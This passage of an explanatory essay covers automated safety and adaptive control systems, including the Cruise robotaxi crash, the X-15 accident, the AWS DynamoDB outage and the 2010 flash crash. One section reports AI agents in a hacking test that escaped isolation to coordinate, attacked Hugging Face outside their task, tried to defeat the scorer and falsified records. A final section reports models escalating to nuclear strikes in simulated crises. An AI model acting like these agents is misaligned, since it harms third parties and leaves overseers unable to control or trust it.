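| Erroneous activation that creates a collision risk near an airport | 1 in 10,000 flight hours |
| Erroneous activation that creates a collision risk en route | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |

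The limits on creating a danger are 10 to 100 times stricter than the limit on failing to remove one, in keeping with the rule to do no harm first. To judge the overall effect, LeClair and colleagues use a risk ratio:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{\text{unpreventable} + \text{unresolved} + \text{induced collisions}}{\text{collisions without the system}}$$

Unresolved collisions are those the system tries but fails to prevent, and induced collisions are those it causes. Suppose a fleet would have 100 crashes without the system and has 18 with it: 10 that no such system could prevent, 5 in which the recovery fails and 3 that the system causes. The risk ratio is 0.18, a large improvement, but the three induced crashes involve people who were in no danger. LeClair and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, on which a safety system contributed to fatal crashes, as a reason to examine induced collisions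 separately from the total.

Unnecessary activations turned out to be the larger practical problem. Hook and colleagues ran another version of the NASA software through more than 60,000 simulated emergencies, and it prevented a collision in 98.45% of them. Many of the failures occurred near stalling speed in very mountainous terrain. In a separate study, they fed it the recorded tracks of more than 8,000 flights by Cessna 172s, a common light aircraft. It would have taken control unnecessarily at least once in 34.05% of the flights, mostly near airports, where pilots fly low to land.

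The software already suppressed activations in zones around runways. In one month of recordings, this reduced the share of flights with an activation from about 60% to 34%. But 1,819 activations remained in about 930 flight hours, or roughly two an hour. Imperfect data probably caused some of them, because the recordings left out wind and the researchers had to estimate each aircraft's bank angle. Others came from training flights, in which pilots repeatedly practised landings or rehearsed emergencies.

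LeClair and colleagues reported few nuisance activations, but in only 61 hours of test flying. The FAA's baseline for general aviation is 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours. At two needless activations an hour, pilots would experience about 200,000 of them for every fatal accident of any kind. Even at the proposed limit for cruising flight, they would experience about 100. By the expected-loss comparison, such a system is worthwhile only if a needless activation does almost no damage.

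### The Cruise collision

In October 2023 a driverless taxi's fixed response to a collision made a pedestrian's injuries worse. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the two main responses in its software were to pull over out of traffic or to stop and stay put. The software chose based on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was and how severe it seemed. Pulling over is sensible after a scrape with another car, because it clears the lane.

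*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs a Cruise robotaxi crash from an investigation that the company commissioned. A human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and knocked her into the taxi's path. The taxi struck her at 18.6 miles an hour, ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over with her underneath, dragging her 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. Her body made a wheel slip, which triggered a separate fault response, and the taxi came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact. She survived, but without the fault response the taxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

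Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* summarises the errors that the engineering firm Exponent identified. The software was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car was. Exponent found no hardware or software fault in the ordinary sense. The taxi's perception relied partly on machine learning, but engineers had fixed the choice of response in advance. The software carried out the response meant for a side impact.

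Speed brought no benefit here. Once the taxi had stopped, waiting would mainly have blocked a lane, and the taxi's own movement caused the further injury. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. Koopman recommends that cars wait briefly for remote staff after any collision. He suggests that the designers may have favoured moving off because stranded Cruise taxis had drawn heavy criticism for blocking streets.

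Testing was unlikely to reveal the problem. Cruise estimated that its software would cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At one per 10 million miles, a million miles of test driving would have about a 10% chance of including such a collision. Koopman reports that staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact an "insane hypothetical".

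All 950 copies of the driverless software had the same defect, so any of the taxis could have repeated the mistake, but a single update could also correct the whole fleet. Cruise continued to operate driverless taxis for more than three weeks after the collision. It filed the recall a month after the collision and wrote that the updated software would have kept the taxi still.

### When one rule is enough

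Auto GCAS does not need information about why a jet is diving. The same recovery works whether the pilot has fainted, become disoriented or fixated on a target, because each cause leads to the same measurable danger, which is that the jet's recovery path is about to meet the ground. This weakens the argument that unforeseen harms require adaptation, since engineers do not have to foresee the cause of a danger if they can measure the danger itself and one response is almost always right.

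A car collision is a much less specific trigger. Pulling over is right after some collisions and terrible after others, so the car has to classify the collision correctly. The taxi also lacked the caution that the design rules give Auto GCAS. It moved even though its software had lost track of a pedestrian who had been a few feet away. Koopman proposes another fixed rule, that a car should not move after a collision until it has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone underneath it. This rule would probably have prevented the dragging.

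Learning from experience might not have helped the taxi. One of its side cameras showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software did not recognise them and registered a side impact. A system that misreads its sensors may not detect that its response was a mistake. The correction came from people at Cruise, who investigated the crash, reviewed past driving data and ran simulations. Engineers have also improved Auto GCAS between flights. After the 2010 tests, they adjusted its predictions, recoveries and height margins to prevent more crashes and reduce nuisance activations, then tested it again.

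Revisions of this kind take months or years, so they can't help if the aircraft changes in flight. Auto GCAS predicts its recovery path from a stored model of how the jet flies. If the jet loses part of a wing, the prediction may be wrong and the standard recovery may no longer work. The pilot then has only seconds to find another way to fly the jet.

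## Controllers that adjust themselves in flight

Engineers have worked on this problem since the 1950s under the name of adaptive control. An ordinary flight controller multiplies each error by a fixed number, called the gain, which engineers choose before the flight. An adaptive controller also contains a rule for changing the gain during the flight. Engineers write this rule in advance, but they do not know which gains it will produce.

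### The X-15's adaptive controller

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. A bomber released it at about 45,000 feet. On its highest flights it climbed above almost all of the atmosphere, then glided back to land, usually about 12 minutes after release. Dynamic pressure, the pressure of the oncoming air, ranged from almost zero to 1,889 pounds per square foot. Moving the tail by one degree turns the plane sharply when the pressure is high but does almost nothing when it is near zero, so a gain that suits one condition is wrong for the other.

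One of the three X-15s carried an adaptive controller made by Honeywell. It raised each gain until the control surfaces began to tremble slightly at the frequency where the control loop would become unstable. It then adjusted the gain to keep the tremble below a preset size. The tremble marked the largest gain the plane could tolerate at that moment, so the controller did not need to measure speed or air density.

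NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reviews the 65 flights with this system. The aircraft responded to the stick in nearly the same way wherever there was enough air to steer by. Engineers did not need accurate aerodynamic data to design the controller. In a simulator, the aircraft still handled acceptably after researchers changed its stability so much that a pilot could not have flown it without the controller.

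In flight, the benefit was greatest during re-entry. The gain was already high in the thin upper air, so the controller damped most of the aircraft's swaying before the air thickened. Pilots find this hard to do by hand because the swaying keeps changing frequency and a badly timed correction makes it worse.

For most of the flight, pilots rated the adaptive system on one X-15 about the same as the fixed-gain systems on the other two. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems* (1970), concluded that adaptive systems offered no substantial improvement in handling, even for an aircraft with the X-15's performance. The fixed-gain systems' damping varied, but at ordinary air pressures it never fell low enough to bother pilots. Outside the atmosphere, the adaptive X-15 was clearly better, partly because of other features, such as an autopilot that held the aircraft's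 attitude.

Ten lasting electronic failures occurred in the adaptive system over the 65 flights, and pilots noticed only one. NASA attributes this partly to the adaptive gain. If one of two parallel channels failed, the other raised its gain to compensate. That is useful during re-entry, but it also hides the loss of the backup from the pilot.

### Aircraft made unstable on purpose

A harder test is to give a controller an aircraft that behaves differently from the one it was designed to fly. According to Aerospace America, NASA's Learn-to-Fly project flew several unmanned aircraft in Virginia in 2018 to see whether they could determine their own aerodynamics in flight. *Learn to Fly Test Setup and Concept of Operations* lists a small powered aeroplane and four gliders.

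The software adds small programmed movements to the control surfaces, measures how the aircraft responds, and updates a mathematical model of its aerodynamics five times a second. The controller sets its gains from the latest model. In *Online Control Design for Learn-to-Fly*, Snyder, Bacon and colleagues call this learning control because the model retains evidence from earlier in the flight, which what they call a purely adaptive controller does not do.

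In the hardest tests, a hidden feedback loop made the powered aeroplane unstable by moving its left elevator. The controller could not command that elevator or measure its movement, and its initial model was of a stable aircraft. When a gust lifts the nose of a stable aircraft, the airflow pushes it back down. Static margin measures this tendency, and when it is negative the nose keeps rising. The hidden loop produced a margin of about −10% on one flight and −16.4% on another. At −16.4%, the remote pilot could barely control the aircraft with the stick at or near its limits. Under the controller, the nose swung up and down a couple of times before the aircraft settled and flew to its waypoint. Repeating the test gave similar results.

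These flights are good evidence for the weakest premise in the case for autonomy, that adaptation can avert a fast harm nobody foresaw. The recovery took a few seconds, and for much of that time the controller was still using the wrong model. Snyder, Zhao and Hovakimyan explain in *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (2021) that a fast adaptive component kept the aircraft stable while the software gathered data. Because of the risk, the team never let the software fly the unstable aircraft without that component, so the flights do not show how much it contributed.

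The researchers could prove that the desired behaviour was stable if the controller kept each model for at least 2.15 seconds, but in flight it could change models every 0.2 seconds. An aircraft can be stable without meeting this condition, and this one stayed under control, but the proof did not guarantee that it would.

Some flights ended before the software had learned enough. Woodstock, an unconventional glider released from a balloon, crashed twice. On its first release, the controller immediately pulled the nose up, and the tail hit the balloon's support structure and stopped working. On the second, the controller began a turn to stay within the test range, apparently before it had an adequate model, and the glider stalled into a spiral. A faulty altimeter then triggered a landing mode, which commanded the nose up and kept the glider stalled.

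A simpler controller made the powered aeroplane rock from side to side with growing force until the pilot took over. This happened because the team had paused the learning while the aircraft was flying at half its target speed, so the controller kept the same gains as the aircraft accelerated. The roll gain was 0.5, about eight times the 0.06 that had worked at the target speed.

Snyder and colleagues also describe a conflict between learning and control. A good controller suppresses disturbances, including the small test movements from which the software learns, so the steadier it holds the aircraft, the less evidence the software has for improving the model.

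### The simplest adaptive controller

Three short equations describe an adaptive controller and the system it controls:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ax + u, \qquad u = -kx, \qquad \frac{dk}{dt} = \gamma x^2$$

Here x is the error, for example how far the nose has moved from its intended angle, and u is the correction. The designer does not know the number a, which describes the aircraft. If a is positive, an uncorrected error grows. The gain k sets the strength of the correction, and γ sets how fast k adapts.

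Substituting the second equation into the first gives

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (a-k)\,x$$

The error grows while k is smaller than a and shrinks once k is larger. Since k rises as long as any error remains, it eventually exceeds a, however large a is. The error and x² then go to zero, so k stops rising.

Dividing the equation for x by the one for k and integrating shows where the gain ends up:

$$x^2 + \frac{(k-a)^2}{\gamma} = \text{constant}$$

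If the initial error is small, k finishes about as far above a as it started below. With a = 1, γ = 1, k starting at 0 and an initial error of 0.1, the error grows for about three seconds and peaks near 1, by which time k has reached 1. Over the next three seconds the error falls back to 0.1, and k settles near 2. The controller reaches a workable gain without any information about a, but only after the error has grown tenfold.

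### How the gain drifts

Real sensors are noisy. Suppose the reading is the true error plus fast noise with a mean square of 0.01, so a typical reading is off by about 0.1. Because the rule squares the reading, positive and negative noise both raise k instead of cancelling out. Even when the true error is zero, k rises by about 0.01 per second, and nothing in the rule can lower it.

This would do no harm if corrections took effect instantly, because any k above a would keep the system stable. In practice there is always some delay. If a correction takes effect 0.1 second late, it responds to an error that has already changed. A weak correction still works, but a strong one pushes the error past zero and then pushes it too far back. The system reaches the limit of stability when it can oscillate steadily at some frequency ω, which requires

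$$k\cos(0.1\,\omega) = a, \qquad k\sin(0.1\,\omega) = \omega$$

For a = 1, the solution is a gain of about 15.1. A gain that starts at 2 and rises by 0.01 per second takes roughly 1,300 seconds, or about 22 minutes, to reach that value.

For nearly all of that time the true error stays small and the aircraft appears to fly well, so only a record of k would show the problem. Once k passes the limit, the error swings back and forth more than twice a second, and each swing is larger than the last. Larger errors make k rise faster, which takes it further from the gains that would work.

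A controller that adapts faster recovers sooner but also fails sooner. With γ = 10, the error in the first few seconds peaks near 0.33 instead of 1, but noise drives the gain to the stability limit in about two minutes.

Control engineers use the term parameter drift when an adaptive controller's parameters diverge. Sensor disturbances can cause this drift, which can make the controller unstable (Chee, Oveissi and colleagues, 2023, *Experimental Flight Testing of an Adaptive Autopilot with Parameter Drift Mitigation*). The notes and procedures that a language-model agent writes for itself can drift too, although no comparable equation predicts how.

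The direction in which a controller's gain drifts depends on its adjustment rule. The X-15's controller could raise or lower its gain. Electrical noise usually pushed the gain down because the noise resembled the tremble that signalled instability, and this left the aircraft with weaker control than it needed. The gain could also drift too high when slack in the mechanical controls kept the tremble from appearing.

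### Remedies and their price

The simplest remedy is a dead zone, a range of small errors to which the controller does not adapt. In the example, it could ignore any reading below 0.3, three times the typical noise. If the noise follows a bell curve, only about one reading in 370 is larger than that, and the climb to the stability limit takes around 12 hours instead of 22 minutes. However, the controller also ignores real errors below 0.3. Noise that never exceeded the threshold would cause no drift, so the designer has to judge how large the noise can get.

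A cap on the gain gives firmer protection. With k limited to 5, noise can never push the example system to its stability limit. But the designer has to choose the cap before knowing what will go wrong. If damage raised a from 1 to 6, keeping the aircraft stable would take a gain between about 6 and 12, which the cap would rule out. The cap therefore removes some of the controller's ability to handle unforeseen problems, which was the reason for making it adaptive.

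A third method, leakage, steadily pulls the gain back towards a default value:

$$\frac{dk}{dt} = \gamma x^2 - \sigma\,(k - k_0)$$

With a default k₀ of 2 and σ = 0.01, noise raises the gain only to about 3, where the upward push balances the pull back toward the default. The drawback is that the controller also loses adjustments it still needs. Suppose damage raises a to 4. The error grows, k climbs to about 5, and the aircraft recovers. With only noise pushing it up, the gain then leaks back below 4 in a little over a minute, and the error begins to grow again. This cycle repeats for as long as the damage lasts.

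In earlier work, a quadcopter's adaptive autopilot kept changing its gains after the quadcopter was already flying acceptably, until the autopilot failed. Chee and colleagues tested dead zones on that quadcopter. They flew it along the same winding path with a fixed-gain autopilot, an adaptive autopilot without a dead zone, and adaptive autopilots with three kinds of dead zone. All four adaptive versions followed the path more closely than the fixed one. But without a dead zone, the gains drifted, and from 20 to 50 seconds into the flight the quadcopter pitched rapidly back and forth. All three dead zones suppressed this shaking. The simplest, which ignores small errors and passes larger ones on unchanged, allowed the least drift.

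The shaking quadcopter followed its route about as well as the others, so the path error did not reveal the drift. An operator who judged the autopilot by position alone would have rated it an improvement on the fixed version. The dead zones had little effect on path-following. But Chee and colleagues flew one quadcopter on one short mission, so the dead zones may only have postponed the trouble.

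### The X-15 flight of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams was flying the adaptive X-15 on a research flight to about 250,000 feet. The right wingtip carried a measuring probe with a commercially available motor. It had worked on lower flights, but nobody had tested it for the conditions at high altitude, where its high-voltage part could produce electric arcs. Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give the sequence to the second:

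| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:30:07 | The bomber releases the X-15 with all systems working normally. |
| 10:31:07 | At about 90,000 feet, the probe's motor begins to arc and disturbs the aircraft's electrical system. |
| 10:31:28 | Adams reports warning lights for the flight computer and the instruments. |
| 10:31:40 | Adams rocks the wings for an experiment and exceeds the planned angles. The nose starts to drift slowly to the right. |
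| 10:32:28 | Adams reports that he has lost the pitch and roll dampers. |
| 10:33:01 | Ground control tells him that his heading is good. |
| 10:33:05 | Adams takes direct control of the small rockets that turn the aircraft in thin air. |
| 10:33:39 | Adams reports that the controls seem "squirrelly". |
| 10:33:53 | The electrical disturbance ends. |
| 10:34:01 | Adams reports a spin. |
| 10:34:30 | After three turns, the aircraft comes out of the spin into an upside-down dive at 45 degrees. |
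| 10:34:37 | The adaptive controller begins to drive the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed. |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft begins to break up. |

Adams died in the accident. Almost three minutes passed between the first disturbance and the spin, so people had time to intervene early on. The data reaching the ground had become erratic, and its altitude and speed readings disagreed with the radar. The flight controller on the ground had acknowledged the warning lights but continued to reassure Adams. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it at that stage.

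Adams's main attitude instrument was also confusing. It had two modes, and shortly after the warning lights came on he switched it to the one pilots seldom used. When he later took direct control of the rockets, his inputs fitted the normal mode, which suggests he was misreading the instrument. He did not correct the sideways drift. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation impaired him during the climb or the experimental maneuvers, although earlier accounts had speculated that he was prone to it.

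The last phase was much faster. Seven seconds after the aircraft came out of the spin, its control surfaces began to oscillate, and 17 seconds after that the aircraft started to break up.

### What part adaptation played

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), give the adaptive controller a major role in their explanation of the accident. They built a computer model of the aircraft and its controller, and simulated the electrical disturbance by making the right-hand control surface 80% less effective. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and went into a spinning dive, while the adaptive gain oscillated. On their account, the failure changed the aircraft so much that the controller's gains were inadequate even though it could adjust them.

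The researchers then replaced the controller with a modern adaptive design that keeps its parameters within bounds, accounts for the limits of the control surfaces and has a mathematical proof of stability. The simulated X-15 completed its flight despite the same failure. The researchers conclude that a modern controller would have flown all of the roughly 200 X-15 missions safely.

The simulation does not support a claim that strong. The 80% loss is an assumption that reproduces many of the events, but other failures might reproduce them too. Software steers the simulated aircraft along its planned path, so the simulation cannot test whether a pilot's misreading of the display led to the spin. The simulated aircraft also never recovered from its spin, while the real one did. The modern controller had advantages besides its adaptive rule, including measurements of more of the aircraft's motion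 and baseline gains for ten points along the planned route. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), the same researchers write more cautiously about how the controller and the aircraft "might have led" to the crash.

Jeb Orr, a control engineer who worked on NASA's later review, gives adaptation a smaller role in starting the accident. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) analyses reconstructed flight data and simulates the adaptive system. Orr and his coauthors trace the loss of control to electrical, flight-control and instrument failures that together affected the aircraft and the pilot's decisions. In this account, the arcing motor started the accident, and the poor display and the silence from the ground allowed it to continue.

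The adaptive controller still played a large part in the destruction of the aircraft, which Barshi and colleagues, including Orr, attribute to loads from the oscillating control surfaces. Engineers already knew that the system tended to oscillate when its gain was at or near the maximum. Adams was supposed to switch it off when he took manual control, but the evidence suggests he forgot. Barshi and colleagues think switching it off would probably have prevented the oscillation.

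This could happen because of the system's design. In very thin air the control surfaces have almost no effect, so the gain rises to its maximum. It then has to fall quickly as the aircraft descends into thicker air. Thompson and Welsh explain that very large signals could overload the electronics and hide the tremble that should have lowered the gain. The gain then rose above the safe level, and the control surfaces oscillated as fast as they could move. The X-15 used the same tail surfaces for pitch and roll, so an overload in one left no control over the other. On two flights this had made the aircraft briefly uncontrollable in roll.

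The evidence does not show that adaptation caused the spin. An X-15 with fixed gains, the same arcing motor and the same display might well have spun too. There is a stronger case that the adaptive system ended Adams's chance of recovering afterwards. In NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge*, Orr says the oscillation had seemed benign when engineers considered the flight-control system alone, but became deadly in combination with the other failures. A method of analysis available in the 1960s could predict the oscillation, and he warns that designers who relied only on simulation might miss it today.

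NASA sponsored this review while it was testing an adaptive controller for its Space Launch System, a rocket meant to carry astronauts. The rocket's fixed-gain controller has a simple adaptive component that strengthens the controller's response when the error becomes too large and weakens it when unwanted oscillations appear. In 2013, NASA tested the software on an F/A-18 jet, flying more than 100 trajectories that imitated the rocket's flight, including extreme cases. NASA notes that if engineers knew the rocket and its surroundings perfectly, they could choose the best fixed gains before launch and would not need adaptation.

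## When automatic systems act on one another

A rocket's controller works against wind and gravity, which follow the same laws whatever the controller does. Programs that run data centres, trade shares or defend borders often face other programs that respond to them. A rule that works well on its own can then fail because of how another program reacts.

### A record that no program could repair

Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud computing company, sells a database called DynamoDB that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find the database by looking up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), a directory that returns the numerical addresses of machines that can take the request. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, which must change whenever a machine fails or capacity is added, so AWS updates them automatically. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*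 explains how this automation made the database unreachable in northern Virginia on 19 October 2025.

A program called the Planner monitors the load balancers, which spread requests across servers, and regularly writes a new plan that gives each one a share of the traffic. Other programs, called Enactors, copy the plan into DNS one address at a time. AWS runs three Enactors independently in separate groups of data centres, so that updates continue if one fails. Before an Enactor starts applying a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the one in use. After it finishes, it deletes plans that are much older than the one it just applied.

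Each rule is sensible, but that night they combined badly:

1. One Enactor confirmed that its plan was newer, began work, and ran into unusually long delays.
2. While it kept retrying, the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a faster Enactor applied one of them to every address.
3. The slow Enactor reached the database's main regional address and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its check was out of date by then, and it did not check again.
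4. The fast Enactor ran its clean-up and deleted the old plan, which was many generations out of date but was now live. Every address for the database disappeared.
5. Without an active plan, the records were in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying a later plan.

Programmers call this a race condition because the outcome depends on the order in which programs act. AWS ran several Enactors to make the system more reliable, but doing so also made the race condition possible. None of these programs learned or changed its own rules. Testing each one separately would probably not have revealed the fault, which depended on a rare combination of timings.

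The database became unreachable at 11:48 PM Pacific time. Engineers started investigating at once, traced the fault to DNS by 12:38 AM and restored all the DNS records by 2:25 AM. The outage had also disabled internal tools they needed for the repair, which were not working again until about 1:15 AM. Software could have corrected the record much faster, but the software that was supposed to do this was stuck.

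### Checks that removed healthy machines

Restoring the records did not end the outage. AWS also rents out virtual computers through a service called EC2, whose management software holds a lease on each physical server and renews it every few minutes. Renewal depends on DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring for more than two hours. When the database came back, the software tried to renew them all at once, but there were so many that attempts expired before it could complete them. Each expired attempt added another to the queue. AWS, which calls this congestive collapse, had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 AM engineers began limiting new work and restarting selected machines to empty their queues, and by 5:28 AM every server had a lease again.

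The backlog then delayed network settings for newly started virtual computers, but the software that checks the health of load balancers was already bringing these machines into service. Healthy machines failed their checks, so the software removed them, then put them back when the next check succeeded. This switching overloaded the health-check system. The resulting delays triggered a larger automatic response, which took whole groups of load balancers out of service. Some customers' remaining machines could not carry the traffic, and connections failed.

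AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM. At 9:36 AM engineers switched off the automatic removal, which brought the healthy machines back and ended the connection errors. As with the Cruise taxi's collision, the trigger had more than one possible cause. The same failed check can mean that a machine is broken and should be removed, or only that its settings are late, in which case removing it does harm.

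A smaller failure affected the support centre, where customers report problems. The centre moved to another region as planned, and AWS had designed it to bypass an account-data system if that system stopped responding. But the system kept responding with invalid data, so the bypass did not activate and customers could not open support cases.

AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition and add protections against applying a wrong plan. It is also adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail. Such a limit helps even when nobody knows whether the checks are right, but it can keep some broken machines in service longer.

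One outage is weak evidence against automation, since people could hardly keep hundreds of thousands of records up to date by hand. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* quotes the consultant Roman Siewko, who put availability at 99.84% over the previous year and 99.95% over five years. That is about 14 hours of downtime in one year and 22 hours in five. Automation of this kind seems to fail rarely, but a single failure can cause most of the downtime over several years.

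### The five-second pause

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. Staff of the two US market regulators released their findings on 30 September that year, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account and examines the trading records behind it.

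At 2:32 PM a large investor began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion in total. The investor used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High volume usually means that there are many buyers, but volume also rises when traders buy contracts and quickly resell them, even if nobody wants to keep them.

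A simple model shows how the program could drive itself. Let s be the number of contracts it sells in a minute, B the volume from unrelated trading, and m the number of times each contract it sells changes hands within that minute. Then

$$s_{\text{next}} = 0.09\,(B + m\,s)$$

As long as 0.09m is less than 1, the selling settles at

$$s = \frac{0.09\,B}{1-0.09\,m}$$

Suppose unrelated trading comes to 20,000 contracts a minute. If each contract the program sells changes hands once, the program settles at selling about 2,000 a minute. If each changes hands five times, it settles at about 3,300, and if each changes hands ten times, at 18,000. If each changes hands twelve times, there is no steady rate, and the program sells more every minute until it has nothing left.

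The real program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, absorbed some of the selling at first. But the short-term traders in the study never held more than 6,000 contracts combined, less than a tenth of what the investor wanted to sell. By 2:45:28 PM, waiting orders to buy had fallen below 1% of their level that morning.

At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The safeguard activates when a chain of automatic sell orders is about to push the price outside a preset range. During the pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders, but the exchange completed no trades. The exchange then reopened trading with an auction, which set one price from all the waiting orders. The price stabilised and began to recover.

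Five seconds is too short for most people to work out what is happening. The pause probably helped by stopping each sale from immediately triggering the next and letting buy orders accumulate. The timing strongly suggests that it broke the loop, although this cannot be tested. The pause did not cover individual shares, and some continued to fall. Between 2:40 and 3:00 PM, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

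Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders responded to price changes in the same way during the crash as on the three previous days. Their programs did not malfunction or switch to a new strategy. Behaviour that had been harmless in an ordinary market did nothing to stop a very large sale from overwhelming it. The official account relied partly on an early version of this analysis, so the two are not fully independent. Researchers also dispute how aggressively the investor's program sold. One analysis found that half of its orders were for immediate sale at the market price, while another claimed that none were.

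The exchange still uses automatic pauses. CME Group's *Velocity Logic* describes one that briefly suspends trading when a price moves too far within a set time. According to the brokerage Interactive Brokers, it triggered several times on 9 April 2025, after news of a pause in tariffs. That news gave traders a real reason to change their prices. The safeguard responds to the speed of the movement, so it interrupts justified changes as well as runaway ones.

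### Agents that joined forces

The programs in the AWS outage and the 2010 crash affected each other without communicating. In July 2026, however, AI agents from OpenAI began to cooperate during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models that was not part of the test.

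In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reconstructs the events from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. It found that the attack seemed mainly meant to find out how the test's automatic scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

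Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had received tasks that were accidentally impossible. Trying another approach makes sense when a task is hard, but when it is impossible, no honest approach can raise the score and only cheating appears to bring progress. The agents also believed that the scorer would examine how they had reached their answers. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented any such check, so much of the agents' joint effort went into defeating a safeguard that did not exist.

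METR reports that by cooperating, the agents reached milestones none could have reached alone, often because some ran experiments that risked their own scores to gather information for the others. One agent became a coordinator and, while active, sent an estimated 10% of all assignments. Of 30 agents METR sampled at random, 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it fell outside their tasks.

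The first message on the main message board dates from the evening of 8 July, the attack began on 11 July, and activity declined on 12 July after many of the agents' runs ended. That left ample time for a person to intervene, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were carrying out the attack. Faster decisions would not have shortened the delay, which came from not noticing the attack.

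METR's numbers are estimates, since three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI agents that METR calls often unreliable. Some activity was missing from the data, and the agents under investigation had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records that METR evaluated. OpenAI set the period under review and could remove confidential information, though METR stands by its conclusions. The incident does not show how often agents would form such groups. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, and most of them never used the main message board.

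### Military escalation at machine speed

OpenAI could end its agents' runs, and an exchange can suspend trading for everyone, but two armed forces in a crisis have no shared authority that can stop both. *Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, argues that this makes interacting military AI systems more dangerous than trading programs. One side's system might respond to troop or drone movements, the other side's system might treat that response as a threat, and the conflict might escalate before leaders understood it. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes such "flash wars" as a common concern among researchers.

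Whether an exchange of this kind grows depends on how strongly each side responds. Suppose side A answers each hostile act with one a times as strong, and side B answers with one b times as strong. After n rounds, an act of initial strength x has become

$$x_n = x\,(ab)^n$$

Suppose side A answers each action with 1.2 times the force it received (a = 1.2) and side B with 0.9 times (b = 0.9). Each round then multiplies the strength of the exchange by 1.08, so it doubles in about nine rounds, even though side B always answers with less force than it received. At one round a day, leaders have nine days to stop the exchange before it doubles. At ten rounds a second, they have less than a second. If a and b are both 0.9, each round multiplies the strength by 0.81 and the exchange dies out, sooner at machine speed than at human speed. Speed alone therefore does not cause escalation, but it reduces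 the time available to correct systems that respond too strongly.

According to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, a system designed to maximise the chance of winning a battle may calculate that escalation is its best move whatever the enemy does. If both sides' systems escalate for this reason, both sides end up worse off. Having a commander approve each step might not help, because a commander with only minutes to decide may simply accept the software's recommendation.

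The 2010 crash is good evidence that programs following reasonable rules can produce a dangerous loop faster than people can track it, but it provides little evidence about how likely such a loop is in war. Trading programs can exchange contracts many times a second at almost no cost, while ships and missiles take minutes or hours to reach their targets. Ten rounds a second is plausible for cyberattacks or electronic jamming, but not for air strikes.

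Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, ran a wargame with AI and autonomous systems for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. The wargame shows that speed can have this effect in a simulated conflict, but the result depends on the scenario and on how the designers thought such systems would behave.

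Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action did not have to match the announced intention. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever chose to accommodate the opponent or withdraw, and a few games reached strategic nuclear attack.

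Deadlines changed the models' behaviour. GPT-5.2 seemed passive in games without a deadline and lost all of them. With a deadline, it won 75% of games and was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons. Tests without time pressure could therefore make a model look safer than it would be when advising leaders in a fast crisis. However, the games did not test machine speed, because each side had one move per turn no matter how long it took. They also had winners and losers, which may have made concessions less attractive. Payne built in some escalation by occasionally replacing a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

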